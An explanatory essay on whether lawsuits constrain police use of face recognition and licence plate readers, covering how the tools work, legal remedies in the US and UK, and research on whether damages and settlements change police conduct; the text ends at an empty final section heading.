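# Can individual lawsuits constrain government use of AI surveillance?

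## What is AI surveillance, and what can a court do about it?

AI surveillance is government use of software that automatically identifies, tracks or flags people from images, vehicle sightings or other records. Lawsuits about it often involve two tools, face recognition and license plate readers. Face recognition compares a picture of a face with stored pictures and returns likely matches. Automated license plate readers (ALPRs) are roadside cameras that log passing vehicles in a database police can search. Flock Safety is a leading American supplier of these cameras.

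People have sued over both tools, usually after the harm was done and often for small sums. Whether such suits change what governments do depends partly on what a judge has the power to order and partly on how the tools work, because a court can only correct a harm that somebody can see and prove.

### How a face search works

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, divide facial recognition software into three parts in *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024). A detector finds the face in an image, then crops and resizes it. A neural network turns that picture into a list of numbers called a template. Its developer trains it so that photos of one person give similar templates and photos of different people give dissimilar ones. A comparator then computes a similarity score for two templates. To search a database, the software typically scores the new template against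 every stored one and sorts the results.

The score is easily mistaken for a probability or a "percentage match". Developers pick their own scales (0 to 1, 0 to 100, in one case 0 to 19,000), and no standard fixes how high a score must be before two photos count as the same person. Whoever runs the system has to choose a threshold, below which the software returns nothing. The National Physical Laboratory (2025), Britain's measurement institute, describes a second setting for the number of top matches returned.

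Criminal investigators usually run face recognition searches without a minimum similarity score. The software returns a ranked list of the most similar faces in the database, even if the person in the photo isn't there because police have never photographed them. A human reviewer then has to reject every face on the list, and the National Academies warn that this reviewer may be untrained and under time pressure.

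Searching without a strict minimum score can help police find leads. Given good photographs, the leading algorithms of 2023 found the right person in 99.9 percent of searches of 12 million mugshots, but crime-scene images are often poor. In one test with a badly blurred picture, one algorithm ranked the true match 16th out of 12 million and another ranked it 42nd. Even the better result put 15 strangers ahead of the right person, but a strict threshold would probably have discarded a real lead. The US Department of Justice nonetheless advises police to set a minimum score and to override it only in exigent circumstances.

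Most facial recognition algorithms have higher false match rates for women, the very young and the old, and many also have higher rates for people of African, East Asian and South Asian descent. The National Academies add that these gaps are shrinking as the algorithms improve.

### Live scanning and the arithmetic of false matches

In retrospective face recognition, police investigating a crime compare a saved image of an unknown person with photographs of people they have arrested. British forces run more than 25,000 such searches a month on their national database, according to the UK government's *Police use of facial recognition* (2025). In live face recognition, cameras film everyone who walks past, and software compares each face with a watchlist of people the police want to find. If the similarity score is above the threshold, the system alerts an officer on the spot, who decides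 whether to stop the person. The system immediately deletes the biometric data of anyone who does not match.

Live scanning therefore tests a great many people, almost all of whom are not on the list, so a low error rate can be misleading. The UK government gives a worst case of one false alert per 6,000 faces with a watchlist of 10,000 images, and an 89 percent chance of spotting someone who is on the list. If 60,000 people walk past, the system raises about 10 false alerts at that rate. If 20 of them are on the list, it also catches about 18, so 10 of the 28 alerts are wrong. If only two are on the list, it probably catches both, and 10 of the 12 alerts are wrong. The software is equally accurate in both cases, but the share of wrong alerts is higher in the second because fewer people on the list walked past.

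Actual performance is much better than the worst case. The Metropolitan Police counted 12 false alerts among more than three million faces in a year, or roughly one in 250,000 (*Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*). The share of alerts that are wrong can still be high on a given day. On 9 April 2026 in Harlesden, north-west London, the cameras scanned an estimated 5,998 faces and raised nine alerts (Metropolitan Police, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026*, 2026). One was false, which is under 0.02 percent of faces but about 11 percent of alerts.

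The British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations and got one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Big Brother Watch campaigns against the technology, but its view does not affect the arithmetic. The error rate per face was about as low as the Metropolitan Police's, even though the only alert was wrong. Police forces tend to quote errors per face, but errors per alert are more relevant to a person whom an officer has just stopped.

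The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that eight of the ten false alerts in one Metropolitan Police review involved Black people. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant, and ten cases are too few to settle whether the technology misidentifies Black people more often.

A false alert can do harm without an arrest. In February 2024 officers near London Bridge stopped Shaun Thompson, a Black community volunteer, after the system matched him to a picture of his brother. They threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints (High Court of Justice, *Thompson and Carlo v The Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis*, 2026). Facial recognition is known to confuse close relatives. When researchers put a woman's photo among 12 million others and searched with a photo of her sister, every algorithm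 they tested ranked the woman's photo first.

### How plate readers build a record of movements

A face search usually starts with a suspect or a list, while a plate reader network tries to photograph every passing car. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia describes one such network in unusual detail in *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026), a suit by two residents against their city. Norfolk has 176 Flock cameras in 75 clusters, mostly at busy junctions, in commercial areas and near freeway ramps. They run day and night. Software reads each plate and also records the car's make, type, colour and features such as roof racks or bumper stickers. The images go to a server, where the police generally keep them for 21 days, though anything an officer downloads can be kept longer.

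Officers can search the database by full or partial plate or by a vehicle's features, or pull up everything one camera recorded in a given period. They can also put a plate on a "hotlist", and the system will alert them as soon as a camera detects it.

The experts in the Norfolk case found that the cameras had captured one resident's car about 475 times and the other's about 325 times over four and a half months in early 2025. On days with several sightings, the sightings were on average 45 to 50 minutes and a few miles apart. This is much less than continuous tracking, though it may be enough to show a routine. The police had never looked up either car outside the lawsuit.

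That last fact matters for the law. A wrong face match can lead to a stop or an arrest, which the person at least knows about. But most people in a license plate database never learn whether an officer has searched for them, and they have lost no money or liberty that a court could readily value.

### What an individual can ask for

Judges in the United States mostly test these tools against the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches. A government action is generally a "search" if it intrudes on something that a person reasonably expects to keep private. On that basis, the US Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) that police conduct a search when they obtain a person's phone location history from Google. A magistrate must generally find "probable cause" before issuing a warrant. This means facts that give police fair reason to believe that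 a search will turn up evidence of a crime, or that the person they are arresting committed one.

Courts in Europe usually assess surveillance under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A state may interfere with that right only in accordance with the law and where necessary for an aim such as preventing crime. The law must be accessible and foreseeable, and must contain safeguards against arbitrary decisions.

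An individual who thinks that a government has broken one of these rules has six main routes.

| Route | Who brings it | What it can produce | When it comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages claim | A person whose rights an official or public body violated | Money | After the harm |
| Injunction or declaration | A person who faces continuing or future harm | An order to stop or change a practice, or a ruling on its legality | While the practice continues, sometimes before it starts |
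| Judicial review | A person or group with a sufficient interest in the decision | A ruling that quashes a policy or declares it unlawful | After a public body adopts the policy or takes the decision |
| Motion to suppress | A defendant in a criminal case | Exclusion of evidence | After a charge, usually before trial |
| Complaint to a data protection authority | A person whose data the public body handles | An order to change or stop the use of the data, sometimes a fine | During or after the use |
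| Human rights court | A victim who has exhausted the remedies at home | A finding against the state, sometimes with compensation | Last, often years later |

American lawyers call a damages claim of this kind a constitutional tort. Most such claims use Section 1983, an 1871 civil rights statute that lets people sue state and local officials. Wells (2020), in *Marshall Shapo's Constitutional Tort Fifty-Five Years Later*, notes that the Supreme Court sees these suits as a way to vindicate the right and deter further violations. Officers often escape paying damages through a defence called qualified immunity. Wells also discusses an old distinction between remedies that work as a sword and remedies that work as a shield. Suppression of evidence is a shield, and it helps only people whom prosecutors have charged. Someone whom police arrest on a bad face match and then release has no trial in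 which to exclude evidence, so damages may be the only remedy.

Even a defendant who goes to trial may gain nothing from a good argument. In Chatrie's case, the trial judge found that the warrant for the location data plainly violated the Fourth Amendment, but admitted the evidence because the police had relied on the warrant in good faith. The Supreme Court later agreed that there had been a search, but sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether it was reasonable. Courts do sometimes suppress evidence from AI surveillance. *US judge rules a warrantless Flock search was unconstitutional* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a federal judge threw out evidence after a deputy, prompted by a California plate, ran a Flock search without a warrant. Flock expects a higher court to overturn the ruling. If it stands, the defendant benefits, but the order itself covers only the evidence in that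 case.

The two Norfolk residents challenged the whole camera network, asking for an injunction and a declaration. They could do so only because the judge accepted that collecting their pictures injured them enough to give them standing, the right to bring the case. They lost on the constitutional question in January 2026.

The usual way to challenge government surveillance in a British court is judicial review, in which judges decide whether a public body acted within the law, not whether its policy is a good idea. Thompson and the director of Big Brother Watch argued only that the police's written policy on live face recognition left officers too much discretion, not that the technology was unlawful in principle. The High Court dismissed their claim 19 months after the force had adopted the policy. If they had won, the force could have written a tighter policy and kept using the technology.

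Complaints to a regulator cost little and don't require a lawyer. In Britain they go to the Information Commissioner, who regulates all use of personal data, including by the police. The Commissioner can order a force to change or stop how it uses the data but cannot award damages, which require a separate court claim. The United States has no general federal equivalent. The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints against states under the European Convention on Human Rights. Its judgments bind the state, but it cannot strike down a national law or switch off a camera, and the state chooses how to comply.

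### Four tests of whether a lawsuit constrains a government

Someone can win by any of these routes without changing the surveillance much. "Constrain" therefore has to cover several outcomes, and it helps to ask about each separately.

- **Compensation:** did the person who suffered the harm receive money?
- **Rules of use:** did the law, the agency's policy or the terms of a settlement change what officers may do with the tool?
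- **Amount of use:** did the number of searches, cameras, deployments or people scanned fall?
- **Abandonment:** did the agency give the tool up?

A yes to one of these questions is little evidence of a yes to the others. A city can pay a wrongly arrested man without changing its face search policy, especially if the payment is small compared with how much its detectives value the tool. Rules can also change without anyone receiving money, and use can increase even as the rules improve. After a court ruled in the *Bridges* case that two live face recognition pilots in Wales were unlawful, the police wrote national guidance, and by November 2025 thirteen forces had used the technology. Clear rules may even make a cautious police chief more willing to buy it.

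Reduced use is a separate outcome, since a police force can scan fewer faces because of budget or staffing while keeping all its powers. Abandoning a system doesn't necessarily reduce surveillance either. A city that cancels its own cameras may buy from another supplier or rely on cameras run by others. Norfolk's police can already draw on 43 cameras within the city that third parties operate.

*Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* (Tokson, 2026) reports that more than 80 American cities have cancelled or declined to renew plate reader contracts, and attributes this to a public backlash that included protests, vandalism and accounts of officers using the systems to stalk women. Such a cancellation passes the fourth test, but it counts as an effect of a lawsuit only if there is evidence that the lawsuit contributed to it.

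## How are damages supposed to deter a government, and who pays them?

The usual argument for damages is that paying for one violation gives officials a reason to avoid the next. For a payout to change how police use face recognition, the victim of a violation has to find out, sue and win. The cost then has to reach someone with authority over the software, and that person has to change how officers use it. If either of these last two steps fails, the victim still collects the money, but the suit doesn't deter further violations.

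### Putting a number on the threat

The standard way to estimate the threat is to multiply five numbers:

**Expected cost to the agency = violations × chance of a suit × chance of success × award × share the agency bears**

An agency that cares only about money will take a precaution if it costs less than the liability it removes. It will give up a tool if the liability exceeds what the tool is worth to it.

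The example here is a city police department whose detectives use face recognition to find suspects. Two of the five numbers can come from real litigation, though not from face recognition cases. *Police Indemnification* (2014), by the law professor Joanna Schwartz, counted about 9,225 civil rights suits that ended in the plaintiff's favour in 44 large American jurisdictions between 2006 and 2011. They cost governments over $730 million, or roughly $80,000 each. A reasonable guess for the chance of success is 40 percent. The law professor Alexander Reinert studied suits against federal officers in five court districts, and in three of them more than 40 percent of plaintiffs with lawyers won or settled, according to a Supreme Court brief published by the legal blog Take Care (2019).

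The other figures are assumptions. Suppose bad matches lead to five unlawful arrests a year, one victim in five sues, and the department pays the whole bill. Suppose also that the software costs $100,000 a year and the department values the leads at $250,000, for a gain of $150,000. The expected cost of lawsuits is 5 × 0.2 × 0.4 × $80,000, or $32,000 a year, so the department keeps the software.

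Now suppose the chief could require detectives to find independent evidence before they arrest anyone on a face match. Assume that this rule would cost $50,000 a year in staff time and prevent four of the five wrongful arrests. If $80,000 is a fair measure of what a wrongful arrest costs the victim, the rule would prevent $320,000 of harm. But it would save the department only $25,600 in damages, because only one victim in five sues and only two suits in five succeed. A department that counted only its own money would not adopt the rule. It expects to pay for 8 percent of the harm it does, so awards would have to be 12.5 times as large to cover all of it.

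The table gives the department's expected yearly cost before it adopts any new rule, for the average award and for an award ten times as large.

| Share of the bill the department bears | Award of $80,000 | Award of $800,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | $32,000 | $320,000 |
| One tenth | $3,200 | $32,000 |
| None | $0 | $0 |

A department that pays the whole bill and faces the larger awards can no longer afford to carry on as before, but it still has no financial reason to give up the software. The evidence rule costs $50,000 and cuts the expected bill to $64,000, which leaves the department $36,000 ahead. In this example, the threat of damages leads the department to change its rules for using the software, but not to stop using it.

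If the department pays only a tenth of the bill, awards ten times as large would still cost it only $32,000, which gives it no financial reason to adopt the rule. The assumed numbers of arrests and suits could easily be several times too high or too low, and legal fees would add to the total. But if the department pays none of the bill, its cost is zero regardless of these figures or the size of the awards, so it matters a good deal who pays.

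### Officers almost never pay

Most suits under Section 1983 name an individual officer. The Supreme Court has long assumed that officers pay these judgments themselves, and it designed qualified immunity partly so that the fear of paying would not make them timid.

Schwartz tested whether officers pay damages themselves by sending records requests to 140 police agencies, 81 of which gave usable answers covering 2006 to 2011. Officers paid 0.02 percent of the more than $735 million that plaintiffs received. In the 44 large jurisdictions, officers contributed in 0.41 percent of the successful cases and paid none of the $3.9 million in punitive damages, which courts award to punish especially bad conduct. In the 37 smaller jurisdictions, no officer paid anything. Governments indemnified officers even when a statute or policy forbade it, and even after disciplining or prosecuting them. Some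 government lawyers threatened not to indemnify officers in order to get a cheaper settlement, and the government then paid all of it anyway.

In *A Theory of Governmental Damages Liability* (2007), Lawrence Rosenthal, a law professor and former senior official in Chicago's city government, gives an economic explanation for why governments cover judgments against their employees. He points out that employees who risked ruinous judgments would want higher pay, and that it is simpler for the employer to take on the risk.

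Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, published a review of Schwartz's article that lists stress, publicity and personal exposure as other ways being sued can hurt officers. The reviewer also asks how many officers know that their employer will pay. The reviewer recalls asking a police officer to speak to a law class. The officer said he would much rather be sued than have a court exclude his evidence, because an occasional lawsuit was part of the job. This is only one officer's view, but it suggests that having evidence excluded may worry a detective more than damages do.

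### The police budget may not feel it either

Indemnification moves the cost from the officer to the employer, which could improve deterrence. *Defending Qualified Immunity* argues that employers who pay for their officers' violations have a reason to train them. A police chief can also do more than a single detective about how a department uses face recognition. But the employer is a city or county, and the money may not come out of the police department's budget.

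In *How Governments Pay* (2016), Schwartz found that half of the police agencies in 100 jurisdictions contributed something towards settlements, judgments or insurance premiums, which was more than most scholars had assumed. Among the 62 largest agencies, 26 paid nothing, and those 26 employed just over half of the group's officers. The city police departments in this group contributed less often, with 18 of the 31 paying nothing. The departments that paid nothing are in the bottom row of the worked example's table.

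Departments that pay their own settlements may not be much worse off. Schwartz found several that receive a yearly litigation allocation from the city, county or state. They can't spend leftover money on anything else, and the general fund covers any overspending. On paper, such a department pays 100 percent of its settlements, but the payouts don't reduce what it can spend on other things. The formula should therefore count only the share of a payout that reduces the department's other spending, which is harder to find in a budget document. Small agencies with outside insurance are in a different position, since an insurer can demand changes or withdraw cover.

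The sums are also small next to what governments spend. Police liability came to well under 1 percent of total spending in most of the jurisdictions Schwartz studied. Costs can be higher in bad years, and Rosenthal notes that Los Angeles spent about $70 million settling cases arising from corruption in a single anti-gang unit. A wrongful arrest after a face match is unlikely to cost that much.

Federal agencies are even better protected, because the Judgment Fund, a permanent appropriation created by Congress, pays court judgments and settlements against the United States. A suit against a federal officer for violating the Constitution is called a *Bivens* action, after the 1971 Supreme Court case that first allowed one. Reinert, Schwartz and their colleagues on the brief in Take Care found 171 successful *Bivens* cases against staff of the Federal Bureau of Prisons over about ten years.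 Plaintiffs received more than $18.9 million. Officers or their insurers paid about $61,000 of this, in eight cases, and almost all the rest came from the Judgment Fund rather than the Bureau's own budget.

Those scholars wanted to persuade the Supreme Court that it need not fear making federal officers too cautious. The same figures weaken the case that damages will make an agency more cautious with surveillance. The brief says some deterrence remains, because a suit brings the risk of disclosure, a trial and a finding of liability. Those risks do not depend on the size of the award.

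### Votes and dollars

Damages paid from a general fund leave less money for other uses. A payout that the police chief never notices might therefore worry the mayor or the council, who could then put pressure on the chief. Scholars have argued about this since the law professor Daryl Levinson published *Making Government Pay* in 2000.

Levinson starts from the idea that when a company pays damages, it loses profit and so has a reason to prevent the next claim. A government's leaders want votes rather than profit, and a policy that costs money in court can still be popular. In one of his examples, as Rosenthal retells it, a city randomly searches young men in high-crime areas. The city would pay a lot in damages, but its leaders might gain enough support to continue the searches anyway.

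In a second example, ten citizens vote on a regulation that reduces the value of some people's property. Six of them would gain $2,000 each and the other four would lose $4,000 each, so the regulation does $16,000 of damage to produce $12,000 of benefit. The law requires full compensation for the four, which all ten citizens, including the four, fund through taxes of $1,600 each. The six still come out $400 ahead each, so they vote for the regulation and it passes.

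Face recognition could fit the same pattern. If most residents think it makes them a little safer, and police mistakes fall on a few people, the majority can pay for the mistakes and still want the tool. Levinson also suggests that compensation may make violations more common by weakening opposition. A man who has received a settlement has less reason to campaign against the software that led to his arrest.

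Myriam Gilles replied the following year with *In Defense of Making Government Pay* (2001), which argues that qualified immunity already shields officials from liability for violations that might have some social value. In her view, the remaining violations are so bad that none should occur, so courts need not worry about deterring too much. She also thinks lawsuits hurt politicians politically by exposing damaging information and publicly assigning blame.

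Rosenthal doubts this, saying that Gilles offers little evidence and that he cannot think of a major scandal that a damages suit uncovered. A police investigation exposed the Los Angeles corruption, and the public was furious about the police beating of Rodney King well before King sued. He adds that if suits were so embarrassing, officials would pay extra with public money to settle them quietly.

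I'd expect his objection to be weaker for surveillance, where there is often nothing for a bystander to film.

A lawsuit by two Norfolk residents revealed how often the city's cameras had photographed their cars, which neither they nor the voters would otherwise have known. Because they sought an injunction rather than damages, the case is better evidence for the value of going to court than for the value of a payout.

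Rosenthal accepts that governments respond to politics, but thinks that Levinson draws the wrong conclusion from it. Politicians win elections partly by deciding where public money goes. Every dollar paid to a plaintiff is a dollar they can't spend on a road or a tax cut, and the plaintiff, who feels entitled to it, is unlikely to thank them. So he expects them to be willing to spend some money on preventing claims. He points out that the federal government and 49 states have passed laws that limit their liability for ordinary wrongs such as negligence, which would be odd if they didn't mind paying. He also says that when he worked for Chicago, the city worked hard to keep its liability down, with risk managers and a legal department that fought claims aggressively.

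This is good evidence that governments dislike paying damages, but weaker evidence that they commit fewer violations as a result. A city can pay less in damages by training officers, which reduces violations, or by hiring better lawyers, which makes suits less likely to succeed. Immunity laws also make suits less likely to succeed, although states cannot use them to block Section 1983 claims. Rosenthal himself says that no politician would propose cutting police services to avoid liability. A politician might well agree to a rule requiring corroboration of face matches, which costs much less and is easier to defend to voters.

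Even a mayor who wants change needs the police to cooperate. Schwartz quotes the legal scholar Peter Schuck, who argued that agencies may tolerate minor lawbreaking to keep up morale or pursue a popular goal, and that an order from the top often only begins a long struggle with the officers who must carry it out. A city that pays damages for bad arrests may therefore write a sensible policy that detectives ignore.

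There is also a case for damages that doesn't rely on deterrence, because a payment can be just even if it doesn't change what the police do. *Corrective Justice and Constitutional Torts* (Dauenhauer and Wells, 2001) defends damages as a matter of justice between the victim and the community. As Rosenthal summarises the argument, taxpayers can fairly bear the cost because they are largely the same people as the voters who chose the government. He objects that some voters backed the losing candidate.

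### Why surveillance is a hard case

Wrongful arrest is the surveillance case that best supports the theory that damages deter governments, because the victim knows that something went wrong, has lost time and perhaps wages, and can show a court the harm. But someone who never learns that the lead came from face recognition may sue over the arrest without challenging the software.

Damages would deter far less in the case of plate readers. Suppose a court held that a city's camera network was unlawful after it had recorded 200,000 drivers, and each driver would put the harm from the intrusion at $10, for a total of $2 million. If one driver in 10,000 sued and every suit succeeded, 20 people would collect $200 in total. Awards ten times as large would total $2,000. These figures are assumptions, and the real total would probably be lower, since few people would go to court over $10. American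 courts also usually require proof of physical or emotional harm before they award compensation for a constitutional violation, and most drivers could not show any.

Larger awards would do little here because almost nobody sues. Combining thousands of small claims in one class action would help more, if the drivers could establish standing.

The people who gain from the cameras are also better placed to defend them. Rosenthal points out that people with only a little at stake rarely organise, and that groups with a lot at stake get more than their share of influence. A police department that solves cases with plate readers notices the benefit every week, and the supplier has a contract to protect, while each driver loses a little privacy and may not know it. But the public backlash that Tokson credits with ending plate reader contracts in more than 80 cities came from people with these small,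 scattered losses. That pressure came through local politics, though, and did not need anyone to win damages.

Outside funding can weaken deterrence further. In the worked example, the department paid $100,000 a year for its face recognition software and had a net gain of $150,000. If a grant covered the price, or the supplier offered a free trial, the gain would rise to $250,000. Liability would then have to exceed $250,000 a year, rather than $150,000, before a department with no cheaper precaution available would be better off without the software. The grant would also arrive at once, while a damages bill might take years and come due under a different chief. Rosenthal responds to the problem of delay by arguing that most politicians plan long careers and may still be in office when the judgment comes due, but this is less reassuring if the police chief chose the software.

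## Have lawsuits changed police conduct in the past?

The debate over whether damages deter governments has relied mostly on assumptions about what mayors and police chiefs care about. There is also evidence, though nearly all of it comes from ordinary policing: force, arrests, traffic stops and home searches. *Empiricism and Constitutional Torts* (Schwartz, Reinert and Pfander, 2025) describes a growing body of research on how law affects what officials do, which the Supreme Court has ignored. According to the paper, the Court has relied on "judicial intuition" about how many claims succeed, whether qualified immunity works as intended and how liability shapes officers' conduct.

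The best-documented finding in the research is about whether police departments know what is in the suits against them, a more basic question than how much a lawsuit deters. The research gives no single figure for deterrence.

### Do departments read the lawsuits?

A police chief can't weigh the legal cost of a practice against its benefits without knowing who sued over it and why. *Myths and Mechanics of Deterrence* (Schwartz, 2010) examined whether officials at 26 agencies had this information. Six of the agencies, including New York's and Philadelphia's, appeared to make no effort to learn from suits. City or outside lawyers defended the cases, an insurer or the central budget paid, and the departments neither investigated the allegations nor read the files afterwards.

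A court order or a civilian overseer required 20 of the 26 departments to collect some information about lawsuits. Fourteen had a policy of investigating the allegations and three had a policy of reviewing closed files, but technical faults, mistakes and deliberate obstruction by employees often defeated these policies. Only six departments regularly did either. All 26 were under some outside supervision, so the typical American department probably does less.

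Fifteen years later, the findings were similar. Schwartz (2025), in *Monell's Untapped Potential*, obtained new information on 20 of the original agencies and heard from police oversight officials in 36 other places. In 26 of these 56, officials reported that someone investigates lawsuit allegations or reviews the evidence. Some of these reports are doubtful. Los Angeles County reports doing this, but its inspector general told Schwartz that evidence from civil suits is "almost never meaningfully examined".

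Departments that ignore lawsuits miss a lot of information about their officers' conduct. In 2004 Portland's police auditor found that two-thirds of the suits against the force and its officers described incidents that nobody had raised in a citizen complaint. Even when a department already knows about an incident, the plaintiff's lawyers may question witnesses whom its own investigators never interviewed.

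The threat of damages can backfire by giving a city a financial reason to avoid finding out whether its officers did wrong. *What Police Learn from Lawsuits* (Schwartz, 2012) describes a former Portland ordinance that stopped the police from investigating an incident internally while a lawsuit over it was pending. When the auditor proposed changing this, the mayor objected that the findings might lead to higher settlements. The city council sided with the auditor.

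Paying a settlement doesn't require a department to discipline anyone. An auditor in Los Angeles County reviewed 29 misconduct cases that had settled for more than $100,000 each and found that only eight had led to any disciplinary action.

Most hospitals make some effort to learn from the lawsuits against them. Schwartz (2015), in *Introspection Through Litigation*, suggests that an organisation will study its lawsuits only if it wants to improve, thinks that suits contain useful information and has staff to analyse them. Most police departments seem not to meet these conditions. A chief may see a rise in suits over street stops as a sign that officers are working hard, which is close to Levinson's point that a practice can be costly in court and still popular.

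### What happened where departments paid attention

In the 2012 study, Schwartz examined five departments that were unusual because they used information from lawsuits against them. They were in Los Angeles County, Seattle, Portland, Denver and Chicago. In Portland, reviewers of the suits found several claims that night-shift officers at one station had hit people on the head, and another group of claims that officers had entered homes without a warrant. The department retrained officers on both issues, and both kinds of allegation declined.

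Even a small settlement can lead police to change their policies. A Los Angeles deputy took a police dog for a walk in a park, where it bit a man. The sheriff's department paid his medical costs and a small settlement. It continued to use dogs, but Schwartz reports that the dog unit changed its policies to prevent similar incidents.

The most detailed example is also from Los Angeles. An auditor found that two sheriff's stations accounted for 70 percent of the department's misconduct litigation over six months. The auditor's team studied one of them, Century station, for five months and found that it had too many rookies and that inexperienced deputies were working as trainers. The team recommended changes to staffing, training and policy. The station's share of shootings by the department's deputies fell from 60 percent in 1997 to 10 percent in 1999, although crime and arrests remained stable.

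Two years after that, shootings were rising again, and the auditor found that the department had become less committed to managing its risks.

The fall at Century station is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the auditor picked the station for its terrible record, and unusually bad records tend to improve somewhat even if nobody intervenes. The later reversal makes it more plausible that the auditor's attention mattered, but it also suggests that the benefit lasted only as long as the attention did.

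The county's litigation costs fell by $30 million during the auditor's first five years, and the auditor's fee was about $1 million. Some of that saving probably came from better legal work, since the department had also become more active in defending its cases. Schwartz does not try to measure the effect of lawsuit data separately, because the five departments were trying several reforms at once.

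Lawsuit payouts did help to start the process. In 1991 the Los Angeles Times reported that suits against the sheriff's deputies had cost $32 million since 1988. The county board, which was also facing an outcry over four shootings that August, appointed a commission to investigate. This gives some support to Gilles's view that lawsuits hurt politicians through publicity, but the payouts and the shootings came to public attention together, so it is hard to say whether either alone would have led the board to act.

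### Written rules and what officers do with them

The political scientist Charles Epp is more hopeful. In *Making Rights Real*, he argues that the threat of liability, combined with pressure from activists, spread written rules and training through American police departments. This can be true even if Schwartz is right that few departments study their own lawsuits, because a chief who has never read a case file may still hear from activists, other chiefs and the city's lawyers that departments without a policy on force lose in court.

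Epp and Schwartz also measure different things. Epp measures whether departments adopted recommended practices, not how often officers broke the law afterwards.

Police training is a common response to a lawsuit. The Chicago police randomly assigned officers to different dates for a course on treating people with respect and neutrality, so researchers could compare trained officers with those still waiting. The first analysis found large falls in complaints and in the use of force. But *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs* (2021), a statistics paper, reported that this analysis had not adjusted for the different sizes of the groups trained each month. A corrected analysis found no significant effect on complaints and a borderline effect on force. The plausible effects ranged from almost nothing to a worthwhile improvement, so the course may have worked, but a city that settles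 a suit by promising more training cannot be sure it will improve police conduct.

Dodd is more pessimistic than Epp. In *Civil rights suits against the police are an essential tool* (2015), she finds that Section 1983 suits tend not to produce effective policy reform even when the plaintiff wins, because cities pay and accept no responsibility for change. She and Epp may both be right if one suit achieves little but decades of suits, backed by a campaign, change what police chiefs regard as normal.

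### The insurer as regulator

An outside insurer has a stronger reason than a city's budget office to care why a police department keeps losing in court. The law professor John Rappaport interviewed more than 30 insurance representatives, lawyers, police chiefs and others for a study of these insurers. In a summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2016), he explains that insurance policies often cover punitive damages and deliberate acts such as assault. Such broad coverage weakens a department's reason to be careful, so insurers try to reduce claims themselves.

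Insurers can demand written policies, training or the dismissal of particular officers. Departments have reason to comply because they need coverage and fewer claims may lower their premiums. In a review of Rappaport's study for Jotwell, Jack Preis adds that insurers can compare claims across many towns, so they may see a problem before any one department does. Insurers also don't have to please a police union or win an election.

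Rappaport does not claim to show that insurance reduces misconduct, and interviews could not establish that. Preis notes that Epp's data cast some doubt on the insurers' role, though those data were nearly two decades old by 2018.

Insurers' influence over police also varies by city. Large cities mostly insure themselves, sometimes with commercial cover for very large judgments, according to the LPE Project, a forum for scholarship on law and political economy. Mid-sized cities often join a risk pool, in which local governments share their losses, and about 30 percent buy cover directly from a commercial insurer. An's *Liability Insurance For Police May Benefit Citizens* reports Rappaport's finding that many small departments receive no misconduct claims. So insurers have the most influence over departments that are seldom sued and the least over big-city forces such as Chicago's.

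In *An Insurance-Based Typology of Police Misconduct* (2016), Rappaport argues that insurers are best at controlling excessive force, because the injuries are expensive and immediately apparent. They have much less reason to worry about violations that rarely lead to large awards. Preis gives racial bias as an example.

### The trouble with counting payouts

The most direct way to test whether lawsuits deter misconduct is to see whether it falls after a department pays. But the departments with the most misconduct also tend to pay the most, so simply comparing departments could make lawsuits look harmful even if they helped. Chicago paid $295 million to resolve police suits from 2019 to 2022, about $143 million of it in cases naming officers with more than one payout in that period. The payments didn't stop the city from being sued again over the same officers, but we can't tell from these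 figures how many more suits there would have been without the payments.

Payouts are also a poor measure of conduct. Ouss and Rappaport studied 23 years of insurance claims against roughly 350 law enforcement agencies with the same insurer in *Is Police Behavior Getting Worse?* Over the last decade of the data, lawsuits and payouts rose while claims fell. Claims come earlier in the process and depend less on what lawyers, judges and juries decide, so they are probably a better guide than payouts to how often police cause harm.

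*The Heat is On*, by Bird and Shannon, studies what officers did after lawsuits rather than what cities paid. It matches every civil suit filed against a police department in North Carolina from 2003 to 2011 with records of traffic stops from 2002 to 2016. After a new suit, a department's officers made 16 percent fewer stops a month.

This is a large effect, and a lawsuit could plausibly make officers more cautious, since they choose whether to make many of these stops. But a suit may follow a violent incident that had already brought bad publicity, and the publicity may have caused the fall. Unusually heavy enforcement could also produce both more stops and more suits, after which stops would return to normal.

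Even if the suits did cause the fall in stops, the people who gained were not necessarily those the police had treated worst, because it appeared to benefit white motorists. The fall also doesn't show whether the remaining stops were lawful.

### Reform under a judge's supervision

Since 1994, the US Department of Justice has also been able to investigate a police department for a "pattern or practice" of unconstitutional conduct and sue to change it. These cases often end in a consent decree, a settlement that a judge enforces while an outside monitor checks that the department complies. The decree usually sets new rules on training, complaints and supervision. Dodd says the results have been impressive where departments fully carried out the reforms, and she thinks those results go well beyond what individual damages suits achieve.

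The United States has nearly 18,000 police departments, but by Campbell's count the Justice Department has opened just over 70 investigations of them since a 1994 law authorized it to. Individuals can't start these investigations, although lawsuits and complaints may help draw the government's attention.

The effects of these decrees are hard to isolate, because federal investigations often follow a notorious incident. By the time a monitor arrives, the department may have a new chief and a hostile press, and officers may already be holding back. A before-and-after comparison would attribute all of these effects to the decree. Judicial supervision is also slow and uncertain. Schwartz found that departments under court order still took years to build even basic systems for tracking lawsuits. But most of the departments that collected such information did so because they were forced to, which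 suggests that compulsion works better than waiting for them to do it voluntarily.

Suits over police hiring offer a cleaner comparison. Harvey and Mattia studied successful race discrimination cases against law enforcement agencies between 1970 and 1986, which led to remedies that included affirmative action in hiring and promotion. Because the cases succeeded at different times in different places, they could compare agencies before and after a plaintiff's win with other agencies over the same years. They link the suits to a fall in crime against Black residents. That outcome is different from police misconduct, and the plaintiffs were challenging employment practices. Still, managers make hiring decisions centrally, so a court order to change them doesn't depend on each officer's cooperation in the street.

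### Which findings apply to surveillance tools

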